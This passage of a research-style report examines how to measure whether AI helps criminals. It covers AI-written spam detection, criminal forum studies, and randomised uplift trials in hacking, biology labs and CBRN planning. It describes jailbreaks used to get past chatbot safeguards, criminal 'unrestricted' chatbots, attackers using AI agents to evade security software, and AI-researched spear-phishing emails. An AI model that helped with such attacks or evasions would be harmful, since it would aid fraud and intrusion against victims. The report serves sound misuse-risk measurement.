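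Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could build their own, and suggested that they wanted Anthropic to notice. If she is right, the case is weak evidence of how state hackers use AI when they are trying to hide.

### Detecting AI-written text

Researchers can also look for signs of AI use in the attackers' messages. This doesn't require access to an AI company's records, and it can cover far more attacks than investigators could examine by hand.

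*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) applied three detectors to hundreds of thousands of emails, sent between February 2022 and April 2025, that the security company Barracuda had identified as malicious or unsolicited. Nobody knew which emails AI had written, but the researchers assumed that people had written those sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They therefore counted any of these earlier emails that a detector flagged as a false positive. They also generated emails with language models to check how much AI writing the detectors could catch.

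All three detectors showed a steady increase in AI-written email after ChatGPT's release. Using the most precise one, Hao and colleagues estimate that by April 2025, AI had written at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise attacks, in which a fraudster typically asks a company for a payment. The FBI applied its AI label to only 0.5% of the complaints it received about this crime in 2025, but that label depends on victims mentioning AI.

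#### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human-written texts that it correctly leaves alone. The false-positive rate is 1 − specificity. The flagged texts are a mixture of correct detections and mistakes:

measured share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

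Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98.5% flags 2,000 of 100,000 emails, a measured share of 2%. The true share is (0.02 + 0.985 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.985 − 1) = 0.005 / 0.885, or about 0.6%. That is 565 AI-written emails, of which the detector catches about 508. People wrote the other 1,492 flagged emails, about three quarters of all those flagged, even though the detector wrongly flags only 1.5% of human-written emails.

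The next table applies the formula to three measured shares, again with a sensitivity of 90%.

| False-positive rate | True share if measured share is 1.7% | If 14% | If 51% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 15.5% | 56.6% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 14.6% | 56.2% |
| 5% | impossible | 10.6% | 54.1% |
| 10% | impossible | 5.0% | 51.3% |

"Impossible" means the formula gives a negative number. A detector with a false-positive rate of 5% would flag more than 1.7% of the texts even if people had written all of them.

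*Beyond speculation* (2025) ran two detectors on texts that professional fact-checkers had examined, and counted only the detections with the highest confidence. It concluded that language models had generated or modified at least 1.7% of the texts from 2023. It used detections in texts from 2019 and earlier as a baseline, since these must be false positives or the work of older tools such as translation software. The baseline is essential because a false-positive rate of just 1% would account for more than half of the 1.7%.

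Hao and colleagues' estimate for spam is much less sensitive to false positives than the 14% for business email compromise. Even with a false-positive rate of 10%, about half the spam would still be AI-written. The researchers could measure the false-positive rate only on emails from 2022, and people's writing may have changed since, partly because they read so much AI-written text and partly because more of them use software to correct their grammar. If the rate had risen from 1% to 5% by 2025, a measured share of 14% would correspond to a true share of 10.6% instead of 14.6%.

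Missed AI-written emails lower the measured share. A detector may miss them if attackers edit the text afterwards or use models that the researchers didn't test. If the detector caught only 60% of AI-written emails, with a false-positive rate of 1%, a measured share of 14% would mean a true share of 22%. These misses are a good reason to treat the published figures as minimums.

Detection may also get harder as AI writing becomes more like human writing, and Sublime Security quotes a warning that reliable detection may be impossible. Sensitivity would then fall towards the false-positive rate, bringing the formula's denominator close to zero. With a sensitivity of 10% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the denominator is 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the measured share changes the estimated true share by 20 percentage points.

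#### From AI-written emails to uplift

Even a perfect detector would measure the share of emails written with AI, not the share of spammers who use it. Suppose ten spammers each send 100 emails a day, and then one starts using AI to reword his message and sends 1,000 a day. AI now writes 1,000 of the 1,900 daily emails, or 53%, although only one of the ten spammers uses it. This may partly explain the result in Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), since it includes examples of spam that seem to be reworded versions of one message.

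The sample also leaves out any email that Barracuda failed to recognise as malicious. If AI makes messages better at getting past filters, the data omit the most successful AI-written emails.

According to Barracuda, the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the human-written ones, but conveyed no more urgency. The researchers conclude that attackers were using AI mainly to polish their English, not to change their tactics. Spammers were sending enormous amounts of email before they had AI, so most of them would presumably have sent something anyway. To estimate uplift, Barracuda would need to know whether recipients fell for the polished versions more often.

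### Incident databases and the expert verdict

Databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collect cases largely from news reports. They can include crimes committed with any company's model, or with a model that no company monitors. They also often describe the harm to the victim, which usage records rarely do. Bengio and colleagues report that monthly incidents involving AI-generated content in the OECD's database have risen significantly since 2021.

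These databases depend on victims who are willing to talk and journalists who find the story interesting. Bengio and colleagues note that people and institutions often keep quiet about AI-enabled fraud out of embarrassment or fear of further harm. Journalists are also more likely to cover a video call with a fake executive than a fluent phishing email. The bias may change over time. Once AI becomes an ordinary part of fraud, reporters may stop mentioning it, and the number of recorded incidents could fall while the use of AI rises.

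A database of AI incidents has no entries for crimes committed without AI, so it cannot be used to calculate what share of any type of crime involved AI. It also lacks a comparison group for judging whether AI made the crimes worse.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues considered this kind of evidence for four types of threat:

| Type of threat | Trend from 2024 to 2025 | AI's part in the trend |
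| --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing and deepfakes | Up | Very likely contributed |
| Covert influence campaigns | Remained high | Likely contributed |
| Theft of data and passwords | Up | Limited, probably secondary to other factors |
| Development of attack tools | Up | Appears to have contributed, probably secondary |

"Very likely contributed" does not specify how much AI contributed. Bengio and colleagues base the statement on AI being clearly capable of the task and on several reports of offenders using it. Both could be true whether AI had increased phishing by 1% or doubled it. One of their sources reports a 32% rise in identity-based attacks but says only that the rise "may reflect" more use of AI.

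They concluded in February 2026 that incident reports and threat intelligence "rarely allow for confident attribution", because a trend could come from AI or from something unrelated. They consider it well established that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in their operations, but uncertain whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks. Anthropic's later cases involve much more autonomous use of AI, which strengthens the evidence that attackers use it for serious work but shows much less about how many of the attacks would have happened without it.

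### Losing sight of offenders who run their own models

The best evidence of AI use comes from companies that host models, but offenders can avoid those companies by running open-weight models on their own computers. *How Durable is Our Visibility* predicts that they will do so if open-weight models become about as cost-effective as hosted ones, if safeguards on hosted models become too restrictive, or if most attacks don't require the best model. The AI Security Institute's tests found that open-weight models trail the best models by months and can cost far less to run, so some offenders may already have good reason to switch.

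The number of misuse cases that AI companies report could then fall while misuse grows. Suppose 1,000 offenders use AI, 800 of them through hosted models, and the companies hosting those models catch half of the 800, or 400. Two years later, 2,000 offenders use AI, but only 500 use hosted models. The companies still catch half, so they report 250 cases. Reported cases have fallen by 38% while the number of offenders using AI has doubled.

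The offenders who remain visible would also be less representative, because the most careful ones have the strongest reason to leave. Among the cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic found its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, used in only one, which involved illicit distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its outputs). It credits safeguards for the absence of malicious cyber activity on those models. That is plausible, but offenders who expected Anthropic to block them may have taken the same work to a model that nobody monitors.

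Other sources of evidence may also become less useful. Attackers can split their work across several companies' models, so each company sees only part of it. They can also use AI to leave fewer traces in a victim's network, or to imitate the signs investigators look for. Criminal forums, which do not depend on AI companies' records, may reveal less if conversations move to private channels.

#### What shared records could add

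*How Durable is Our Visibility* proposes that governments set up an exchange where AI companies, cloud providers and others pool what they know about attacks by AI agents. It also recommends research into better forensic tools, and honeypots, decoy systems that attract attackers so defenders can study them. Google already combines records from its Gemini model with evidence from real incidents, so it can sometimes see both what an attacker asked Gemini for and what happened to the victim.

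Companies and other organizations could identify AI's part in an attack by exchanging records. An AI company might know that someone used its model to write a certain piece of malware, while a hospital's investigators have the same malware but don't know where it came from. Matching the two records would establish that the attackers used AI, what they used it for and how much damage followed.

Matched records could also help estimate how many cases everyone has missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way. They mark some fish, release them and check how many turn up in a later catch. Suppose AI companies identify 200 attacks that involved AI, investigators independently identify 150, and 30 attacks are on both lists. The investigators found 30 of the companies' 200, or 15%. If they also found 15% of all AI-involved attacks, the total is 150 / 0.15 = 1,000, and 680 of those attacks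 are on neither list.

The companies' list never includes attacks that used self-hosted models. The estimate can still account for them, but only if investigators recognise AI in those attacks as often as in attacks that used hosted models. They probably recognise it less often, because malware that contacts a hosted AI service is easier to recognise, so the true total is probably higher than 1,000.

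To help measure uplift, the exchange would also have to record attacks that apparently did not involve AI, in the same format, including how long each attack took, how many people were behind it and whether it succeeded. Researchers could then compare a gang's attacks before and after it adopted AI. The comparison would still have confounders, since the gang may have recruited better hackers in the same months. But it would follow the same offenders over time, unlike Chainalysis's comparison of scammers who buy AI with those who don't.

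## What offenders say about AI on criminal forums

Criminal forums offer some evidence on whether offenders adopt AI, which neither benchmarks nor crime totals measure. Offenders use the forums to swap methods, sell tools and complain about products that don't work. The forums also include people who tried AI and gave up, or never saw a use for it, whereas AI companies' usage records cover only people who used it.

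*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) is the broadest study of this kind. It uses CrimeBB, an archive at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre of more than 100 million forum posts from over 15 years. The forums cover hacking, stolen accounts, romance scams, video game cheating and schemes for making easy money online.

The paper's title refers to two imagined futures. In a "stand-alone complex", one person can buy a ready-made set of AI agents that does the work of a whole gang. In "vibercrime", offenders use chatbots for coding and routine tasks, but the business of crime stays much the same.

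### From 100 million posts to 3,200 threads

Hughes and colleagues searched the archive for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "AI" and found 808,526 threads. They kept the 97,895 that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025.

The thread count includes discussions that aren't about AI, because a thread matched if even one post contained a search word. The search words included "model" and "prompt", which have many other uses. Almost nine in ten of the matching threads started before ChatGPT was released.

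The researchers then used software that groups similar threads into topics. It found 122 topics, 11 of them related to AI, and none of the 11 ever had more than 100 new threads in a month. Those counts are too low, because when the researchers checked six boards devoted to AI, they found that the software had failed to place 44% of the threads in any topic.

Finally, the researchers read about 3,200 threads themselves. Roughly 600 came from random samples, and a language model had flagged the other 2,603 as being about AI-assisted coding or hacking. About 80% of the flagged threads were relevant, but the model was almost always wrong about their content. For example, it labelled 106 threads as cases where AI had helped someone overcome a barrier, and the researchers rightly ignored that figure. They also found that the flagged threads alone would have been misleading, because other uses of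 AI were far more common than coding in the random samples. One researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions.

### What forum members used AI for

Newcomers got little out of AI. The most publicised products were criminal chatbots such as WormGPT, which sellers advertised as having no safeguards. The apparent developers of one admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Forum members often asked for free access, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that anyone had used these chatbots to learn hacking or build working tools.

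Many members instead tried jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a mainstream chatbot's safeguards. From late 2024 they complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. The researchers conclude that safeguards slow offenders down even when they don't stop them.

Members who could already program found AI more useful, mostly for routine work. One had tried ten scripts for downloading emails before ChatGPT wrote one that worked. Much of this coding was for lawful jobs or hobbies. Several members warned that a beginner would not notice the chatbot's mistakes or know what to ask it. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw or make malware meaningfully better. When one member posted a guide to disguising malware with the Chinese model DeepSeek, another joked that such opponents would give security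 analysts very little work.

AI had a clearer role in spam, bots and romance scams. Spammers used it to fill websites with text and earn advertising money, and bot operators used it to make fake accounts look more human. Romance scammers used it to talk to more victims at once, create more convincing pictures and voices, and get fake accounts past identity checks. One seller of fake personal content replied to customers in a cloned voice, sent a "verification" photo to those who asked for more, and occasionally made a live deepfake video call.

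The forums contained little about using cloned voices or video to defraud companies, beyond links to news stories. Such fraud may be rare, or the people who commit it may not use these forums.

### Ready-made tools and crowded markets

Hughes and colleagues explain these results through the economics of cybercrime. Since the 2000s, offenders have increasingly rented services and reused other people's code. Someone who wants to knock a website offline can pay a service to do it, without knowing how the attack works. Offenders therefore had more trouble getting the money out, managing customers and avoiding bans than writing code, which rarely held them back.

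Ready-made tools on forums change the counterfactual. Suppose a newcomer would need 40 hours to write a password-stealing program alone, 5 hours to write it with a chatbot, and 1 hour to set up a program he found on a forum. The chatbot saves 35 hours compared with writing the program alone, but without it he would have used the forum program, so using the chatbot takes him 4 hours longer. A trial in which the comparison group has no ready-made tools would measure the 35-hour saving and overstate how much the chatbot helps him.

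A crowded market can also cancel the gains from AI. Spammers complained that each website earned less because people were asking chatbots instead of searching, and Google was putting AI summaries above its links. They responded by using AI to make more websites. If a spammer goes from 100 sites earning $10 a month each to 300 sites earning $3 each, his monthly income falls from $1,000 to $900 while his spam output triples. In the earlier risk models, this is a volume uplift of 3 with no benefit to the offender. Some romance scammers also complained that they were losing victims to AI companions.

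The researchers also argue that criminal businesses are slow to innovate. They have no outside investors, their competitors may rob them, and the police may arrest them, so they mostly adapt products that lawful companies have already made reliable. The security company ReliaQuest observes that rather than the smartest model, many offenders want a cheap one with few restrictions that is good enough for the task.

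### Invitation-only forums and a fraud community

CrimeBB covers forums that anyone can join. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) also covers elite forums that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. Its data came from Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal forums and employs Paquette. A search for discussions of AI's malicious uses between January and July 2025 returned 12,707 threads, and the researchers kept 163 of them, from 21 forums.

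A study of forum threads concluded that AI use was still at the "experimental curiosity stage". As in CrimeBB, forum members found AI more promising for scams than for malware, and they dismissed several criminal chatbots as scams. The threads mentioned 27 criminal AI products, but only six came up more than twice.

Dupont and colleagues also found some more ambitious projects. One seller offered an AI system that would phone victims in several languages and talk them into handing over security codes. In March 2025, members of the elite forum Exploit asked for a section on AI, and one of them complained that they were "lagging behind". The forum created the section.

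The agreement between the two studies matters because elite forums probably include the skilled offenders missing from CrimeBB. But 163 hand-picked threads cannot show how common AI use was. The selection also left out every thread about fake sexual images, for which Hughes and colleagues found a seller charging $1 a picture in 2023.

In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI came up in nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a dark-web forum modelled on Reddit. They searched all posts and comments from February 2018 to January 2026 for AI terms.

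| Subject of the communities | Posts and comments | Mentions of AI | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Fraud methods | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forged identity documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Stolen cards and data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Attacking banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering money | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

Mentions of AI became roughly 20 times as frequent after ChatGPT's release, but still made up only 0.30% of the total. They were rarest in the two communities most directly involved in obtaining money. This is consistent with AI not yet having helped much with the steps that limit how much fraud offenders can commit.

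The percentages are probably too low. The published search terms include neither "AI" on its own nor DeepSeek, the second most mentioned mainstream tool in Dupont and colleagues' data. Offenders may also use AI without mentioning it. For example, a money launderer who has a chatbot write his emails to a bank has little reason to mention it when asking for advice about a frozen account. Sundriyal and colleagues say they cannot tell whether AI is of limited use at these stages, adoption is just slow, or offenders don't discuss it in semi-public forums.

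### Forum talk about the models of 2026

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* calls the Dupont findings likely outdated because they stop in July 2025. Hughes and colleagues later extended their own data to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads. New matching threads appeared about four times as fast as the earlier average. The researchers do not discuss this increase, which could come from more talk about AI or from changes in what the archive collects.

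Researchers found that forum members began using Claude for coding on a large scale in January 2026, around the same time as lawful programmers. Beginners still struggled. Many members announced that they had finished a program with AI's help, then complained that they could not make money from it. Others said that coding work was becoming scarce and prices were falling. These complaints are what one would expect if AI made code cheaper but made customers and victims no easier to find.

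The evidence for 2026 is thinner. The researchers read 575 threads from the extended data, 548 of which the language model had flagged. They had already found that choosing threads this way exaggerates the importance of coding, so they may have missed changes in fraud.

Security companies' studies also suggest gradual adoption. Sophos found a lot of scepticism on criminal forums in November 2023, and a year later found a handful of offenders starting to use AI, mostly for tasks such as spam and gathering public information. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Sophos saw AI hacking tools regularly on sale. The launch of Mythos Preview had apparently set off a burst of discussion. Many forum members thought company executives were overreacting to the new models, while others feared for their income.

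The security company BI.ZONE examined more than 7,400 posts from forums and Telegram channels for its *Threat Zone 2026*. According to its *Dark AI* (2026), at least seven forums had threads devoted to AI-powered attacks, but the company concluded that full automation was not yet attainable.

*Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes research by the company Bitsight, which found that by October someone was selling an autonomous hacking tool that ran on stolen API keys, and that talk about AI agents had risen by 67%. One product doesn't show that there is a market for such tools, and the forums have a long history of AI products that didn't work. But the product matters because Hughes and colleagues had found no serious hacking tools for sale with a language model built in, and had treated their absence as evidence that AI wasn't changing much.

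### Whether quiet forums mean low uplift

One argument is that useful criminal techniques leave traces on criminal forums. If AI were transforming cybercrime, some forum members would sell tools and guides, and others would show off their results. Because AI is fashionable, sellers would have good reason to advertise a real success. The argument is reasonable, especially for techniques that a beginner could copy.

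How much offenders talk about AI is a poor measure of how much they use it. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early in CrimeBB and then declined, which Hughes and colleagues interpret as a sign of success, because spammers no longer needed advice once their methods worked. They interpret the decline in talk about criminal chatbots as a sign of failure. Both interpretations may be right, since the researchers read the threads as well as counting them, but no one could tell success from failure using the counts alone.

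The content of the posts is also biased. Sellers exaggerate what their products can do, and programmers whose status depends on skill have a motive to belittle AI. One programmer wrote in a Dread discussion that AI produced poor malware, then added, "I am probably trying to protect my job out here". An unknown number of posts come from undercover security analysts, who have to join in to keep their cover.

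Offenders with a valuable technique may keep it to themselves. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analysed what attackers had typed into AI tools, using records taken from the attackers' own computers. Sophos investigated an operator who carried out ransomware attacks and also used AI agents to find ways around security software, work that Sophos says would have taken a human developer weeks. Hughes and colleagues saw almost no discussion of this use of agents.

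Their finding about beginners has exceptions. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, describes an unskilled attacker who breached 14 companies with AI agents doing most of the work. The skill barrier had fallen for at least this beginner, though one case cannot show that beginners in general benefit.

The security company Flashpoint claims that offenders now produce malicious code and phishing campaigns mostly with private AI systems, where defenders cannot see it. Some of this surely happens, but it is hard to know how Flashpoint established that unseen activity makes up most of the total.

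Forums could provide better evidence than how much their members talk about AI. Dupont suggested to Help Net Security, in *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, that defenders track how many criminal sales listings claim to use AI, but more listings could make that claim just because it attracts buyers. Prices would be harder to fake, and Hughes and colleagues propose following the price of fake sexual images, which should stay higher if safeguards make the images difficult to produce.

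The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals, study finds* overstates the CrimeBB results, since the researchers did find AI in regular use for spam, bots and romance scams. Their data are much stronger evidence against a narrower claim, that by mid-2026 AI had given large numbers of beginners an easy way into hacking. If 10,000 beginners had found a method that worked and 1% of them had started a thread about it, there would be 100 such threads among the original 97,895, and a researcher who read 20,000 typical threads would expect to find about 20 of them. But the researcher would find no threads about 20 professional gangs that had used AI to double their attacks and told nobody.

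## Randomised trials of people working with and without AI

In an uplift trial, researchers recruit people, randomly give some of them access to AI, set everyone the same task and compare the results. Forum posts and usage records can show what offenders did with AI, but not how the same people would have done without it. An uplift trial comes closer than any other method to showing that difference.

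Assigning AI at random breaks the link between using it and everything else about a person. In the earlier example of 200 fraud crews, large crews adopted AI more often, so AI seemed to more than double the number of frauds even though it had no effect. If a researcher could instead give AI only to 100 crews chosen at random, each group would contain about 50 large crews and 50 small ones and complete about 600 frauds a month. The ratio would be about 1, correctly showing no effect. Random assignment also tends to balance things that nobody thought to measure, such as how hard the crews work.

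Chance can still leave the groups uneven. About one in 15 random assignments would put at least 57 of the large crews in the same group, and a 57–43 split alone would make one group look 1.2 times as productive as the other. Such imbalances are rarer with larger groups, and a confidence interval shows how much they could affect the result.

In the NeuroGrid hacking contest, teams registered as either human-only or using AI agents, rather than being randomly assigned. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of teams with AI agents finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of human-only teams. Teams that set up a hacking agent are probably keener and better prepared than average, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with AI.

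### What researchers have to fix in advance

Random assignment makes the comparison between people with and without AI fair, but the result can still depend on how researchers design the trial. They choose the participants, the task, the time allowed, the measure of success and the tools available to the group without AI.

Choosing the comparison group's tools is difficult. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. Some studies gave the comparison group only basic internet search, while others provided different software or access to human experts. A chatbot will seem much more useful compared with a search engine than compared with an expert. Many search engines also now show AI answers, which researchers have to block to keep the comparison group free of AI.

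The model can also change during a trial, and the result then mixes the effects of two versions. One interviewee who was planning a cybersecurity study noticed that a model refused more requests after an update.

Researchers should also name their main measure of success before seeing any data. With 20 independent measures and no real effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% significance test by luck. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims. The stricter threshold would cut the chance to about 10%, but a trial would need about 70% more participants to detect the same effect.

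Even in a well-planned trial, people in the comparison group can secretly use a chatbot at home. Participants also know which group they are in, because there is no chatbot equivalent of a placebo pill, and they may try harder or give up sooner as a result.

### RAND's hacking trial

The AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 people who took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

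The challenges involved breaking into networks, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. They formed three attack chains, each covering an attack from start to finish. Participants had up to eight hours and used the models as chatbots, so they had to carry out the attacks themselves.

On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with a technical background. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most estimated effects on completion were not statistically significant.

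AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave novices some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. If motivation was part of it, AI could matter even to people who were capable of working out the first steps alone but would have quit before they did.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences were not significant either. They are also hard to interpret, because they cover only people who finished, and AI may change who finishes. Suppose four out of ten novices would finish without AI, taking four hours each. With AI, those four take two hours each, and two more novices finish, taking seven hours each. The average time with AI is 3.7 hours, so AI appears to save little time, although it halved the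 time for the four who would have finished anyway.

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups. The trial therefore measured uplift from models with their safeguards on. An offender with an unrestricted open-weight model would avoid the refusals but would probably have a weaker model.

#### What effect could 157 people reveal?

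Statistical power is the chance that a trial will produce a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With two equal groups, the smallest difference in success rates that they can detect with this power is roughly:

smallest difference ≈ 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the average success rate across the two groups and n is the number of people in each. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power.

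| People in each group | Detectable difference if the average success rate is 50% | Detectable difference if 10% succeed without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 40 points | 32 points |
| 39 | 32 points | 25 points |
| 78 | 22 points | 17 points |
| 500 | 9 points | 6 points |
| 1,600 | 5 points | 3 points |

(The last column uses a version of the formula that allows the two groups to vary by different amounts.)

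With all 157 participants, RAND could reliably detect a difference of about 17 to 22 points. Only some participants were novices, and RAND's summary does not give their number. If they made up half the sample, with 39 in each group and an average success rate of 50%, the 95% confidence interval around their 18-point increase would run from about −4 to 40 points. If AI really did raise completion by 18 points, a trial with that many novices would produce a significant result only 37% of the time.

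So the lack of statistical significance is poor evidence that AI gave novices no help. The 18-point increase is not an established figure either, because the data would also fit an increase of 2 points or 38.

The difference between novices and technical participants is even less certain. Novices gained 13 points more, but under the same assumptions the interval around that gap runs from −18 to 44. A trial would need about 1,850 participants to detect a 13-point gap reliably. Aguirre and colleagues rightly describe their evidence of greater uplift among novices as limited.

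Small trials also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 39 people per group, an observed difference must be at least about 22 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 18 points, every significant result in the expected direction will overstate it. A journalist who reports only the significant trials will therefore make AI look more useful to hackers than it is.

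### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biology has a similar gap between answering questions and doing lab work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) identifies the skill needed to carry out complex procedures as one of the main barriers to a novice making a biological weapon. A written test can fail to measure that skill at all.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of hands-on work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some safeguards switched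 off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

The main measure of success was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The effect of AI could therefore have been anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

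The interval is wide because the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The actual rate without AI was 6.6%, which left them only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that raised success to about 12%.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-culture task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. It became significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended at least 35 sessions, but that restriction weakens the randomisation, because the remaining groups would no longer be comparable if AI had kept some struggling participants from dropping out or frustrated others into leaving.

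Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the AI group. This is weaker evidence than 21 wins in 22 independent comparisons, because people who reach a late step must already have passed the early ones. If a few more people in the AI group get started, the group can be ahead at every later step.

After seeing the results, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a tripling of the success rate is unlikely, at least for these models and participants.

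### The same question at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 biology novices questions and programming tasks from eight benchmarks, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with AI.

The paper reports an odds ratio of 4.16 for novices with AI but describes them as 4.16 times more accurate. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and they grow faster than accuracy does. Going from 5% to 17% makes people about 3.4 times as accurate.

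The study was also only partly randomised. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned the 47 participants with science or engineering backgrounds, who did only the programming and long-form tasks. The other ten participants answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Alternating is a reasonable design because it compares people with themselves, but the results from six of the eight benchmarks depend on only those ten people, however many questions they answered.

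| | Laboratory trial | Computer study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Assignment to AI | Random | Random for 47, alternating for 10 |
| Work | Physical tasks over eight weeks | Questions and code, up to 13 hours per task |
| Success without AI | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Success with AI | 5.2% | Over 17% |

The age of the models can't explain the difference, since both studies used models from around mid-2025. Safeguards can't easily explain it either, because some were switched off in the laboratory trial.

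The main reason is probably that a chatbot can do all of a computer task but only part of a laboratory task. On one molecular biology benchmark, the models scored 0.49 alone, while novices using them scored 0.25. The novices could have improved their scores by copying the models' answers more often. In the laboratory, participants still had to handle the cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. For one task, the models often suggested the wrong materials. Participants with AI placed their first orders sooner, but were about as likely as those without it to order the right materials.

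The advantage of AI also depends on what information the comparison group has. On one virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper. Novices without AI then scored 0.58 and those with AI 0.53, so the advantage of AI disappeared. The researchers had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, which makes this result less reliable. Ready-made hacking tools on criminal forums similarly reduce the advantage of AI.

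Both results can therefore be right. AI could triple novices' scores on written questions and still make little difference to whether they can complete the physical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests, computer analyses and laboratory work, and suggests separately measuring stages such as planning, troubleshooting and physical execution.

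#### Plans that experts grade

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study that tested planning alone. The researchers asked 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with a pre-release model and others with only a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written each one.

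The researchers, most of them at Amazon, defined "material" uplift in advance as a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the grading scale. The improvement had to appear both for people who wrote a plan with AI and for people who used AI to revise a plan they had written without it. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Yet experts rated some of the model's instruction as expert-level in all four areas, including 69% of the rated sample in the chemical area. A model can therefore give expert-level instruction without materially improving people's plans.

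The standard is strict, so AI can give some help without meeting it. For example, AI improved some operational aspects of existing chemical plans. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts' estimates of whether they would work are untested. Amazon added safeguards before release, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test.

### Phishing emails written by people and by AI

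Phishing is easier to test realistically because researchers can send harmless emails and count clicks. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 101 people, recruited mainly through universities, to four groups.

| Email | Share who clicked the link |
| --- | --- |
| Adapted from ordinary spam | 12% |
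| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The AI emails were 4.5 times as effective as the spam (54% versus 12%), but this ratio doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because the emails also differed in how relevant they were to their readers. The AI system had searched the web for each recipient's work and interests and used what it found. The experts' email was also relevant to its readers, offering students and researchers a place on a research project. The spam email mentioned a research seminar but was otherwise generic.

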